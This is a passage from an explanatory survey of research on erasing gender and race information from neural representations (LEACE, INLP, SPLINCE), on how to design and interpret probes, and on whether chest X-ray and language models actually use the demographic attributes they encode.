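Always guessing the larger group gets gender right 53.5% of the time. Removing one dimension with R-LACE lowered gender prediction accuracy to that level and hardly changed profession accuracy. INLP had to remove about 100 dimensions to do the same, and profession accuracy fell by seven points.

The gap shrank far less than the leakage, especially when the researchers first trained BERT itself on the profession task. R-LACE then lowered the gender probe's accuracy from 96.9% to 54.6%, but the gap only fell from 0.123 to 0.117. They concluded that the connection between predicting gender from a representation and treating people unequally is not clear-cut. They also trained BERT with a gradient-reversal adversary. Although the adversary's accuracy ended up close to chance, new linear probes recovered gender from the resulting representations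 more than 99% of the time.

Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to reduce a linear gender probe's accuracy to exactly chance on Bias in Bios, about a hundred times faster than with R-LACE. Profession accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084. (The starting gap differs from the one in the table, so the two papers' figures can't be compared with each other.) But when they refitted the profession classifier on the edited representations, accuracy recovered to 78.1% and the gap rose to 0.158. Most of the fairness improvement therefore came from using a classifier that had not adapted to the edit.

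One likely reason is that the gap compares women and men *within* each profession, whereas LEACE equalises the means over the whole dataset. Ravfogel and colleagues had noticed in 2020 that a classifier can still tell male nurses from female ones even when the dataset as a whole is guarded for gender. In their fairness experiments, they therefore trained each INLP classifier on people from a single, randomly chosen profession. On frozen BERT representations, 300 such classifiers cut the gap from 0.184 to 0.095, while profession accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

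They also tried this version on the dialect tweets from the 2018 experiments, where they could set the correlation between dialect and sentiment. They used DeepMoji representations to predict sentiment. When African-American English made up 80% of the positive tweets and 20% of the negative ones, INLP reduced the gap between the dialects from 0.45 to 0.15, but accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. When both dialects were equally common in each class, INLP reduced the gap from 0.19 to 0.16, and accuracy fell from 76% to 75%. Joint balancing had already removed much of the gap, and INLP removed only a little of what remained.

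### Erasing a property from every layer of a language model

Erasing an attribute from the last layer leaves the earlier layers untouched. To see how much a language model depends on a property throughout, Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to the input of every layer, a procedure they call *concept scrubbing*. They chose part of speech (noun, verb and so on) instead of gender. The layers have to be done in order:

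1. Run the text up to the first layer, fit LEACE there, and edit the representations.
2. Feed the edited representations into that layer to get the input to the next one.
3. Fit a new LEACE edit on this input, and continue to the last layer.

Edits fitted on the unmodified model could fail when applied together, because each edit changes the input to later layers.

INLP is too destructive for this purpose. In a test on single layers of BERT, it removed 360 dimensions, yet a classifier could still predict part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. The method also affected which layer seemed most important, since BERT's predictions suffered most from an edit at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE.

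Scrubbing part of speech with LEACE made the language models much worse at predicting text. For LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, whereas removing the same number of random dimensions left it at 0.69. Spectral attribute removal (SAL), which removes the same directions as LEACE but by plain projection, raised the loss to 3.24. Someone using only SAL would have greatly overestimated how much the model relies on part of speech.

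LEACE's figures may also be too high. A predictor using only word frequencies would score 2.66 on the text used for Pythia, another family of open models. The largest Pythia model scored worse, at 3.20, after scrubbing with LEACE. Removing information about parts of speech shouldn't make a model worse than a table of word frequencies, so editing every layer probably did other damage. Belrose and colleagues had found that LEACE sometimes made representations grow from layer to layer until the computation broke down. They fixed this by mixing it with plain projection. The mixture still guards the attribute, because combining two edits that each make Cov(X,Z) zero also makes it zero.

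### Keeping the task label

LEACE makes the smallest possible edit without regard to what the representation is for. If most nurses are women, the direction that separates women from men overlaps with the one that separates nurses from everybody else, and flattening the first weakens the second. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, added a second condition to protect the task label Y. Their method, SPLINCE (spelled SPLICE in an earlier version), finds the smallest linear edit P such that

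P·Cov(X,Z) = 0 and P·Cov(X,Y) = Cov(X,Y).

This is impossible if the two covariances point in the same direction, since P would have to both remove and preserve that direction. Otherwise, P can be computed with a formula similar to LEACE's.

In the two-number example, suppose that Cov(X,Y) points along (1, 1). Plain projection maps this direction to (0, 1), and LEACE maps it to (½, 1). SPLINCE must keep the direction unchanged, so it maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, x₂). Its mean squared change is 2, compared with 1.5 for LEACE.

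However, the results of all three edits, (0, x₂), (x₂/2, x₂) and (x₂, x₂), contain only the number x₂, so a linear classifier trained on any of them can make the same predictions. Holstege and colleagues proved more generally that all edits that flatten the same directions lead to identical predictions if one refits a linear classifier without a penalty on large weights. So SPLINCE can't preserve task information that LEACE destroys. It can only leave the remaining information where an existing classifier already uses it, or where a classifier with a penalty on its weights can use it with small weights.

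Holstege and colleagues built subsets of Bias in Bios in which being a professor was more or less strongly correlated with being a man. They refitted a classifier with a penalty and tested it on data without the correlation. SPLINCE outperformed LEACE and SAL by more as the correlation in the training data grew, both overall and for the combination of profession and gender with the lowest accuracy.

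Language models are the other case, since retraining their last layer usually takes too much computation. Holstege and colleagues gave Llama models sentence openings such as "the plumber wanted that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. Each profession had one score for stereotype (high for "plumber") and one for factual gender (high for "waiter", low for "waitress"). They aimed to erase the influence of stereotype while keeping that of factual gender. The table shows the factor by which a one-unit rise in each score multiplies the odds of "he" over "she", so 1 means no influence.

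| Edit | Llama 2 7B, stereotype | Llama 2 7B, factual | Llama 3 8B, stereotype | Llama 3 8B, factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 15.71 | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| SAL | 0.80 | 5.90 | 0.87 | 3.50 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 | 0.82 | 13.43 |

All three edits removed the influence of the stereotype and slightly reversed it. SPLINCE kept the most factual information, but preserving the covariance with a label did not preserve how the models used that information. The factual influence rose well above its original level in Llama 2 and fell by almost a third in Llama 3. On a second test, in which the model must identify which of two professions a pronoun refers to, SPLINCE improved accuracy more than the other edits for two of three Llama models. Holstege and colleagues report that SPLINCE can distort representations and sometimes fails in middle layers,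 and that they have no theory of when it should outperform LEACE.

### Where the guarantee ends

LEACE equalises the group means in the sample used to fit it. Another sample from the same population will have slightly different means, so a little linear information usually remains, and the means in a different population can differ by much more. Testing a linear probe on the fitting sample can't reveal this. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), which applies LEACE to medical and other images, points out that a fully trained logistic probe has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on that sample by construction.

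Nonlinear probes can succeed even when the means are known exactly, because groups with equal means can still differ in other ways, as Louizos and colleagues pointed out in 2015. After R-LACE reduced linear classifiers to guessing on the GloVe vectors, a network with one hidden layer still predicted gender with over 90% accuracy.

For the same reason, an edit in the middle of a network doesn't stop the later layers from using the attribute. Suppose a number x is 0 for every woman, and −1 or 1 with equal probability for every man, so that both means are zero. Two ReLU units, computing max(0, x) and max(0, −x), add up to the absolute value of x, which is 0 for women and 1 for men. A single ordinary layer could therefore turn the hidden difference back into a linear one. Ravfogel and colleagues advised people to feed edited representations only to linear classifiers for this reason. Belrose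 and colleagues note that even the probabilities from a linear classifier with several classes can leak the attribute to a second classifier that takes them as input, because the softmax function that produces them is nonlinear. Researchers have since built erasers meant to withstand nonlinear probes too. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) nevertheless write in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* that, before their own method, the choice was between linear erasure that was provable but incomplete and stronger erasure without a proof.

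## What a probe can and cannot show, 2019 to 2022

Most of the evidence so far comes from probes, which can mislead in two ways. A probe can fail even though the representation contains the attribute, because it is the wrong kind of classifier or has too little data. It can also succeed without detecting the attribute itself, by memorising individual words or people, or by using the task label or something else correlated with the attribute. From 2019 on, researchers worked out how to tell these cases apart, mostly while studying how language models represent grammar.

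### Probing for random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a successful probe has found something in the representation or has learned the answers itself. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model that computes a list of numbers for each word in a sentence, to predict the word's part of speech from 45 options. They also invented a *control task*, in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it occurs, so "dog" might count as a preposition in every sentence. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

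A linear probe was right 97.2% of the time on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, giving it a selectivity (the difference between the two) of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points, so it could owe much of its score on the real tags to memorising. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and from 92.8% to 80.6% on the random ones.

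Selectivity also distinguished a trained network from an untrained one more clearly than accuracy did. A linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on the output of an untrained network with random weights that processed the same word vectors. Selectivity was 31.4 points for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained one, so the probe on the trained layer probably depended less on recognising individual words.

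The equivalent control for gender gives each *person* a random label. A probe that could identify the 436 PAN16 authors could learn these labels and predict them correctly for new tweets by the same authors, but not for tweets by authors absent from its training data.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks on the grounds that the best model for such a task only memorises, which makes the task a poor stand-in for real language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. That small gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Selectivity is useful for choosing between probes that do equally well on the real task, but it doesn't measure how much information a representation contains.

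### How cheaply an attribute can be read

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a cost. Suppose that Alice and Bob both have the representations of a group of people, but only Alice knows their genders. The *description length* is the number of bits she must send for Bob to know them too. One way of measuring it, the online code, works like this:

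1. Alice sends the first batch of labels at full price, which is log₂K bits each if there are K possible labels.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice sends the next batch with the help of the probe. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂p bits.
4. They repeat the last two steps until Bob has every label.

If the first batch contains t₁ people, the total is

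L = t₁·log₂K − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where the sum runs over everybody else and p comes from the probe trained on the earlier batches.

Suppose Alice has to send the genders of 1,000 people, half of them women. Without a probe, this takes 1,000 bits, one per person. She sends the first 100 labels this way. With one representation, a probe trained on those 100 people is right 90% of the time and gives its guesses a probability of 90%, so each remaining label takes 0.47 bits on average and the total is 522 bits. With another representation, the probe is right only 60% of the time until it has seen 500 people, and 90% of the time after that, so Alice needs 723 bits. Both probes end up 90% accurate, but the smaller total shows that gender is easier to read from the first representation.

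On ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context, Voita and Titov's probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). But the online code was 302 kilobits long for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. Across the ten probe designs they tried on this layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

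Like accuracy, description length doesn't show why a probe can read an attribute. On unbalanced data, even a representation that stores only the task label shortens the description length of gender labels.

### When a failed probe means nothing

A probe can also fail because most examples contain no trace of the attribute. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) studied gender, race, religion and age in six language models. The probes' AUROC was close to 1.0 when every test sentence contained a word such as "man" or "woman", but between 0.55 and 0.75 on more realistic mixtures, in which most sentences mentioned no group.

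The drop follows from the definition of AUROC. Suppose that one text in ten reveals the author's gender perfectly and the others reveal nothing. In a random pair of texts, one by a woman and one by a man, there is an 81% chance that neither reveals the author's gender, and the probe then ranks them correctly half the time. It ranks the other 19% of pairs correctly every time. The best possible AUROC is therefore 0.19 + 0.81/2, or 0.595, even for a nonlinear probe.

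Suppose an auditor tests the probe on 50 texts by women and 50 by men. If the probe had learned nothing, its AUROC would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.058, so only a result above about 0.595 would be significant at the 5% level. The auditor would miss the signal about half the time. Detecting it in 80% of audits takes roughly 230 texts. Hai and Li's shortcut formula gives only about 40, because it assumes that the two groups' representations overlap heavily, which they did not in any of the six models. If a probe finds no signal in a small sample, the result should count as what Hai and Li call "underpowered", not as "unbiased".

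### A probe that uses the wrong feature

A probe can predict an attribute successfully but still give the wrong location for it in the representation, which matters when a removal method relies on the probe. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, showed that this can happen even when the attribute has its own feature that predicts it perfectly.

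Suppose a representation has two numbers. The first is 1 for nurses and −1 for doctors. The second is positive for women and negative for men, and its size depends on how clearly a person's biography indicates gender. The four combinations of profession and gender in the table are equally common, so the data are jointly balanced.

| Person | Representation | After removing the probe's direction |
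|---|---|---|
| Woman, nurse | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Woman, doctor | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| Man, nurse | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |
| Man, doctor | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |

A probe that uses only the second number gets everybody's gender right, and the people nearest its boundary are 1 unit away. A probe that adds the two numbers also gets everybody right, but the nearest people are 1.41 units away. Support vector machines look for the boundary with the largest such distance, or margin, and logistic regression approaches the same boundary if it trains long enough on groups that a linear rule can separate. A probe trained either way therefore uses profession as well as gender, although profession adds nothing to its accuracy.

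INLP, the method that repeatedly projects out a probe's direction, would now remove the sum of the two numbers. Before this edit, a classifier that predicts profession from the first number alone ignores gender completely. After it, the first number is half the difference between the original two, so the classifier's predictions depend on gender. It can no longer classify the female nurses and the male doctors in the table. A female nurse at (1, 2), whose gender is slightly clearer, moves to (−0.5, 0.5) and is classified as a doctor.

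Kumar and colleagues proved that a maximum-margin probe will use task features whenever those features separate the groups among the examples nearest the boundary of the ideal probe. To test this on real text, they built "clean" classifiers by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on examples from a single group. The attribute could not help these classifiers predict the label, so a good removal method should leave them unchanged. They then ran INLP on the representations of the dialect tweets and the PAN16 tweets. Whenever label and attribute were correlated in the data given to INLP, the clean classifier's accuracy eventually fell below 60%. Stopping INLP early does not reliably solve the problem, because on an artificial dataset in which label and attribute agreed 80% of the time, the classifier already depended more on the unwanted property than it had before INLP by the time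 its accuracy began to drop.

They found no significant benefit from adversarial training on either set of tweets, where they compared each model's accuracy on the rarer combinations of label and group with that of a clean classifier. This is a better test of whether a model *uses* the attribute than the leakage Elazar and Goldberg measured in 2018.

Kumar and colleagues conjectured that any method based on a probe would fail in similar ways. Methods based on group means avoid the problem in the example above. The women's mean is (0, 2) and the men's is (0, −2), so projecting out the difference, or applying LEACE, changes only the second number. But with unbalanced data, the means would also differ in profession, so these methods would damage the first number too.

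In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) measure how much erasing one property damages another. They score how much better a probe predicts a property than the best constant guess does, erase a different property with LEACE, and compute the fraction of the score lost. When they edited representations to separate the task from the unwanted attribute before applying an erasure method, accuracy in the worst-off group was 21.9 points higher on average, with about the same leakage.

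### Removing a property to see what changes

Even a probe that detects the right property can't show whether the model uses it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed removing the property and checking whether the model's predictions change. They used INLP to remove grammatical properties from the last layer of BERT, passed the edited representations to the part of the model that predicts words, and measured how often it still predicted the right word.

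Any edit to a model's representations can reduce its accuracy, so the experiment included two controls. One removes the same number of directions as the original edit, but chooses them at random. The other gives the removed property back to the model as an extra input and retrains the word-prediction layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property was enough to explain the damage.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common answer | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
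|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Before any information was removed, BERT predicted the correct word about 94% of the time. Removing part of speech hurt its predictions far more than removing random directions did. Removing information about where phrases start did not hurt them, even though a probe could detect that information with 85% accuracy. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy showed no relationship to how much removing a property hurt BERT's predictions, though six properties are too few to rule one out.

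Kumar and colleagues' experiments weaken one half of this test. A drop in accuracy after INLP doesn't prove that the model was using the removed property, because INLP can also ruin a classifier that ignores it. Comparing with random directions doesn't solve this, because the directions INLP chooses may contain task information that random ones mostly miss. Restoring the property is a better control. When the 12 part-of-speech categories were restored, accuracy recovered fully, although the extra training contributed to that.

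A more precise edit also helps show whether a model uses a property. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared INLP with mean projection and LEACE, which both equalise group means. In two of three cases, removing random directions did more damage than INLP, which leaves no evidence that the model used the property. This never happened with mean projection or LEACE, and accuracy also recovered better with them when the property was restored.

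A finding of no change also has limits, because all these edits remove only what a linear classifier can read. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probe scores on later layers fell by only 6 to 13 points, so the later layers had largely restored the information.

### Leakage and fair decisions

A model may not use everything it encodes, so lowering leakage may not make its decisions fairer. Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, compared eight ways of training a classifier on the dialect tweets (skewed 80/20) and Bias in Bios. They measured leakage with a nonlinear probe on the last hidden layer, and fairness as the gap in true-positive rates between groups. The table shows six of the eight methods.

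| Method | Tweets, leakage | Tweets, gap | Biographies, leakage | Biographies, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.9% | 0.388 | 98.0% | 0.149 |
| INLP | 86.7% | 0.144 | 97.6% | 0.114 |
| Three diverse adversaries | 78.8% | 0.096 | 88.6% | 0.094 |
| Weighting examples to equalise the gap | 85.7% | 0.099 | 97.2% | 0.116 |
| Gate | 100.0% | 0.099 | 100.0% | 0.096 |
| Contrastive training | 54.2% | 0.119 | 76.3% | 0.157 |

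Gate trains on balanced data and gives the model each person's group as an extra input, so the representation reveals the group completely. Its decisions were still among the fairest on both datasets. Contrastive training pulls together examples with the same task label and mixes examples from different groups. It had by far the lowest leakage, but on the biographies its gap between groups was slightly larger than with ordinary training.

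Shen and colleagues report correlations between the two kinds of fairness of 0.072 on the tweets and −0.222 on the biographies. The individual counterexamples are more convincing, because the correlations depend heavily on which methods the study included, and one of those methods, Gate, was designed to leak.

These results don't contradict the proof that a representation independent of the attribute leads to demographic parity. A leakage of 76.3% is far from independence, and the gap concerns equalised odds rather than demographic parity. Part of the leakage on the biographies may also come from the link between gender and profession.

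*On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) covered 19 language models and found that measures of bias in representations do not necessarily correlate with measures of bias in applications. Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) argue in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* that this is unsurprising.

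In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) reduced gender bias while fine-tuning models, then used description length to measure how easily gender could be extracted. This measure indicated debiasing better than a standard word-association test and exposed cases in which the debiasing was superficial. But according to *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025), Mendelson and Belinkov had used the same kind of probe in 2021 and found that methods for making models ignore spurious correlations increased the biased information in their representations.

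### How to check a representation

Work from 2025 and 2026 has kept these checks and added to them. Somebody who wants to know whether a representation reveals gender or race can proceed in this order:

1. Balance the probe's data jointly, for training and testing, so that the task label doesn't predict the attribute. In *Probing the Probes* (2025), probes trained on equal numbers of examples with and without a concept were often highly accurate while relying heavily on spurious correlates. Joint balancing removes only the correlation with the task label, so other likely correlates need checking too. The method in *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reverses the probe and predicts the representation from several properties at once, which helps to separate the contribution of each.

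2. Hold out people, not just examples. All the tweets or photographs of one person belong on the same side of the split. Researchers now do the same with other things that a probe could memorise. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) lists holding out all examples with a given word as a standard control, and *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes leaving out entire types of scenario. A test set from another source, such as the 100 new Twitter users of 2019, shows whether the signal extends beyond one collection.

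3. Train several types of probe, at least a linear one and a nonlinear one, and report the strongest result. It is still a lower bound. *Excess Separability* (2026) treats a failed probe as weak evidence of absence.

4. Compare the result with chance and with controls. Chance means the best constant guess on the same test data. Shuffling the training labels shows what the procedure scores when there is nothing to find, and an untrained network shows how much the architecture and input provide without training. For text, a classifier that sees only short strings of letters shows how much the surface wording gives away. If it matches the probe, the attribute may still be in the representation, but there is no sign that the network has computed anything beyond the wording.

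5. Calculate the uncertainty, and before accepting a null result, check that the sample was large enough to detect a signal worth worrying about. Splitting the same data five times doesn't produce five independent results. When Hai and Li treated such splits as independent, their test found a signal in pure noise 22% to 37% of the time instead of 5%. Cross-validation by itself also made scores vary 20% to 31% more than the standard formula assumes, so they widened the margin for chance by 40%.

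6. Repeat the test on every layer that anybody will use, including the final scores if people will see them. A clean layer doesn't guarantee that the next one is clean. If other people will receive the representation along with the task labels, the test also has to be run separately within each label.

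## Whether models use what they encode, 2021 to 2026

Amnesic probing showed that a language model can encode a grammatical property without using it to make predictions. The question of whether models use the race and gender information they encode arose in medicine in 2021, when researchers reported that neural networks can tell a patient's race from an X-ray. People have since debated whether networks that detect disease use this ability. Researchers later asked the same question about language models that screen job applicants, where they could edit the representation and see how the decision changed.

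### Reading race from X-rays

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. They had released a first version as *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021). They used three collections of chest X-rays, each with more than 200,000 images, plus CT scans, mammograms and X-rays of hands and necks. On chest X-rays, the networks reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99 for new patients from the same collection and 0.91 to 0.98 for patients from the other two. On mammograms, the AUROC was 0.81.

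Radiologists had generally assumed that nobody could see race in chest X-rays, and a later test supports them. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025), three radiologists with over ten years of experience tried to identify sex, age and race from 480 chest X-rays. A linear probe on a general-purpose X-ray model did better than they did.

The networks might have relied on something that merely differs between groups, such as weight or illness. Gichoya and colleagues tested several such explanations and also degraded the images to find out which information in them the networks needed.

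| Information available | AUROC for race |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, at least 160 by 160 pixels | above 0.95 |
| X-ray with the brightest areas, such as bone, removed | 0.94–0.96 |
| X-ray with added noise | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred X-ray | 0.64–0.72 |
| X-ray, after training with an equal distribution of diseases | 0.75 |
| Age, sex, disease and build, without the image | 0.64–0.65 |
| Disease labels only | 0.52–0.61 |
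| Body-mass index only | 0.52–0.55 |

In most cases, the networks predicted race almost as well from one ninth of the image as from the whole. They did better than chance even at 4 by 4 pixels. When a filter removed the broad shapes and left only fine texture, the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays, but the networks still predicted race well. Gichoya and colleagues could not identify what the networks were detecting and concluded that removing race from medical images might be impossible.

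The result doesn't hold for every kind of image. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022), networks could predict age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, even at a new hospital. They predicted race less accurately, did so poorly at the new hospital, and seemed to infer it from other characteristics that differ between racial groups. For chest X-rays, the figures in the table make that explanation less likely, though they don't rule out a combination of unmeasured traits.

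Training a network to predict race can show that images contain information about race, but not that a network trained to find disease represents race, let alone that its diagnoses depend on it. Gichoya and colleagues tested for representation by training a probe to predict race from a disease network, and it worked even when race and disease were only weakly correlated. On whether diagnoses depend on race, they cited Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, who had found that X-ray models wrongly call Black patients healthy more often than white patients. Gichoya's team wrote that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes, but they had not tested this link and acknowledged that their own work established no new disparities.

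### The same numbers can serve two tasks

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) objected in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that a successful probe can't show whether a model uses race. They illustrated this with coloured shapes, but the same point applies to patients.

| Patient | Representation | Sum | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
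| Ill, Black | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Ill, white | (0, 2) | 2 | −2 |
| Healthy, Black | (0, −2) | −2 | 2 |
| Healthy, white | (−2, 0) | −2 | −2 |

The network's last layer adds the two numbers, giving 2 for everyone who is ill and −2 for everyone who is healthy, whatever their race. A probe that subtracts the second number from the first identifies race every time. The last layer and the probe each need both numbers, so the probe's perfect score doesn't show whether the diagnosis depends on race.

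Glocker and colleagues trained race probes on four encoders to see how much a probe's score depends on training the encoder to detect disease. The table gives the AUROC for telling each racial group from the other two on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford.

| Encoder | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease network, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease network, white patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
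| Network trained on ImageNet photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The ImageNet network was not trained on X-rays, so it can't have learned to use race in a diagnosis, but probes predicted race from its features as well as from those of the disease networks. When Glocker and colleagues trained a network to predict disease, sex and race together, its AUROC for race was about 0.17 higher than that of the probes on the disease network. Disease training had therefore left much of the race information in the images hard for the probes to recover.

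This is a good argument against treating the probe result as proof that a model uses race. It isn't evidence that the disease networks don't use race, because a last layer trained on any of these encoders could use it if that helped predict the labels.

To examine the errors, Glocker and colleagues then set one decision threshold per model so that the *false positive rate*, the share of patients without a label who wrongly receive it, was 20% across all patients. For the label "no finding", a false positive is an ill patient whom the model classifies as healthy. Black patients in CheXpert were on average eight years younger than white patients. If younger patients tend to look healthier on an X-ray, a model that does not use race will still make this error more often for Black patients.

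They corrected for such differences by drawing new test sets from the original ones in CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a hospital in Boston. The racial groups in the new sets were the same size, with similar ages and the same rate of disease.

| Test set and label | White, original | Black, original | White, corrected | Black, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, no finding | 20% | 23% | 20% | 20% |
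| MIMIC-CXR, no finding | 19% | 25% | 20% | 21% |
| CheXpert, effusion | 21% | 16% | 21% | 18% |
| MIMIC-CXR, effusion | 22% | 15% | 22% | 16% |

For "no finding", the gap in false positive rates almost disappeared. Swapping the models gave a consistent result. A model trained on MIMIC-CXR, which has a different mix of patients, produced nearly the same gaps on CheXpert as the model trained on CheXpert.

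On the corrected CheXpert test set, the model still found a smaller share of effusions in Black patients (72%) than in white patients (78%). The researchers plotted the main directions of variation in the representations and saw no clear pattern by race, but the effusion scores were significantly shifted for Black patients. They found no strong evidence that the models use race, but noted that their plots could miss weak links. Systematic misdiagnosis of some groups in the original records could also cause such a gap, and resampling cannot correct for that.

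The correction also changes the question to whether a model treats comparable patients alike. In a hospital whose Black patients are younger than its white patients, the model would still wrongly classify more of the Black patients as healthy.

### Changing how strongly a network encodes an attribute

A more direct test is to change how strongly a model encodes an attribute and see whether its errors change. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown and colleagues (2023) did this by adding a second output that predicts the protected attribute, which was age in their main experiments. Training can use this output to strengthen the encoder's representation of age or, with gradient reversal, weaken it. Repeating the training at different settings produces networks that are trained to detect the same disease but encode age to different degrees.

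Brown and colleagues measured how well a probe could predict age from each network's hidden representations and how unequally the network treated the age groups. If unfairness rises as age becomes easier to predict, the network is probably using age as a shortcut to the diagnosis, but if unfairness stays the same, it has another cause. They applied the test to chest X-rays and then to skin conditions, and found some unfairness that shortcuts did not explain.

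This is stronger evidence than a single probe, because the experimenters set the strength of the encoding themselves. But making an encoder represent age more or less strongly can also change other features that are relevant to the disease. Some use of age is also legitimate, since age affects the risk of many diseases.

The best evidence in medicine that encoding matters comes from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained networks on chest X-rays for four tasks, on eye images for one disease, and on skin images. Across tasks and image types, they could predict age, race and sex from the last hidden layer. Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups. Corrective training methods closed the gaps at the hospital that supplied the training data, but the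 corrected networks were not consistently fair on data from elsewhere. The networks that stayed fair in new settings were often those that encoded demographic attributes least.

There is good reason to expect this, because the link between race and a disease differs from one hospital to another, so a network that relies on the link in one hospital will make different errors in the next. A hospital that can't test a model on its own patients would then do well to choose one that encodes less demographic information. However, the evidence is a correlation across networks. Yang, Zhang and colleagues wrote that encoding "leads to" the gaps, but a correlation can't show this, because a training method that weakens the encoding of an attribute may also change other things that help a network transfer well.

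In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead removed attributes from finished representations. They used six encoders, 230,697 images from MIMIC-CXR and 24 attributes, including 20 illnesses from the patients' records. For each attribute, they fitted a linear regression that predicts the representation from the attribute, then subtracted the prediction from the representation. They then trained new classifiers for ten findings and measured how far the AUROC fell.

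| Attribute | AUROC of a probe for the attribute | Average fall in AUROC for the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | under 0.001 |
| Race, Black or white | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest attribute to detect with a probe, but removing it hardly affected the classifiers. Removing heart failure, which was harder to detect, reduced their performance the most. The fall in AUROC depended mainly on how closely the attribute was associated with the finding among the patients, and this association explained about half of the variation.

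Because the edit was linear, a small neural network could still predict sex and race from the edited representations, with AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.91. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a nonlinear removal method for five of the attributes. Sex and race still mattered least, although removing them now had a small effect.

A more serious objection is that removing race may barely change a classifier's AUROC even when the classifier uses race in a way that matters to patients. Raising every Black patient's score by the same amount doesn't change how Black patients rank among themselves, and if race is only weakly related to the finding, it hardly changes the AUROC over all patients. But it moves more Black patients above the decision threshold, whether or not they are ill.

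### The shared decision threshold

Error rates differ in this way. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) trained 117 chest X-ray classifiers, one for each combination of nine public encoders and 13 findings. Each classifier used a single threshold for all patients, chosen to detect 80% of the cases in the validation data. The researchers then compared racial groups within each of the two hospitals that supplied the MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert data.

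None of the 117 classifiers ranked patients significantly better in one racial group than another in either hospital. But false positive rates differed significantly between groups for 107 classifiers in the first hospital and 54 in the second. The median gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 percentage points in the first hospital and 6 in the second.

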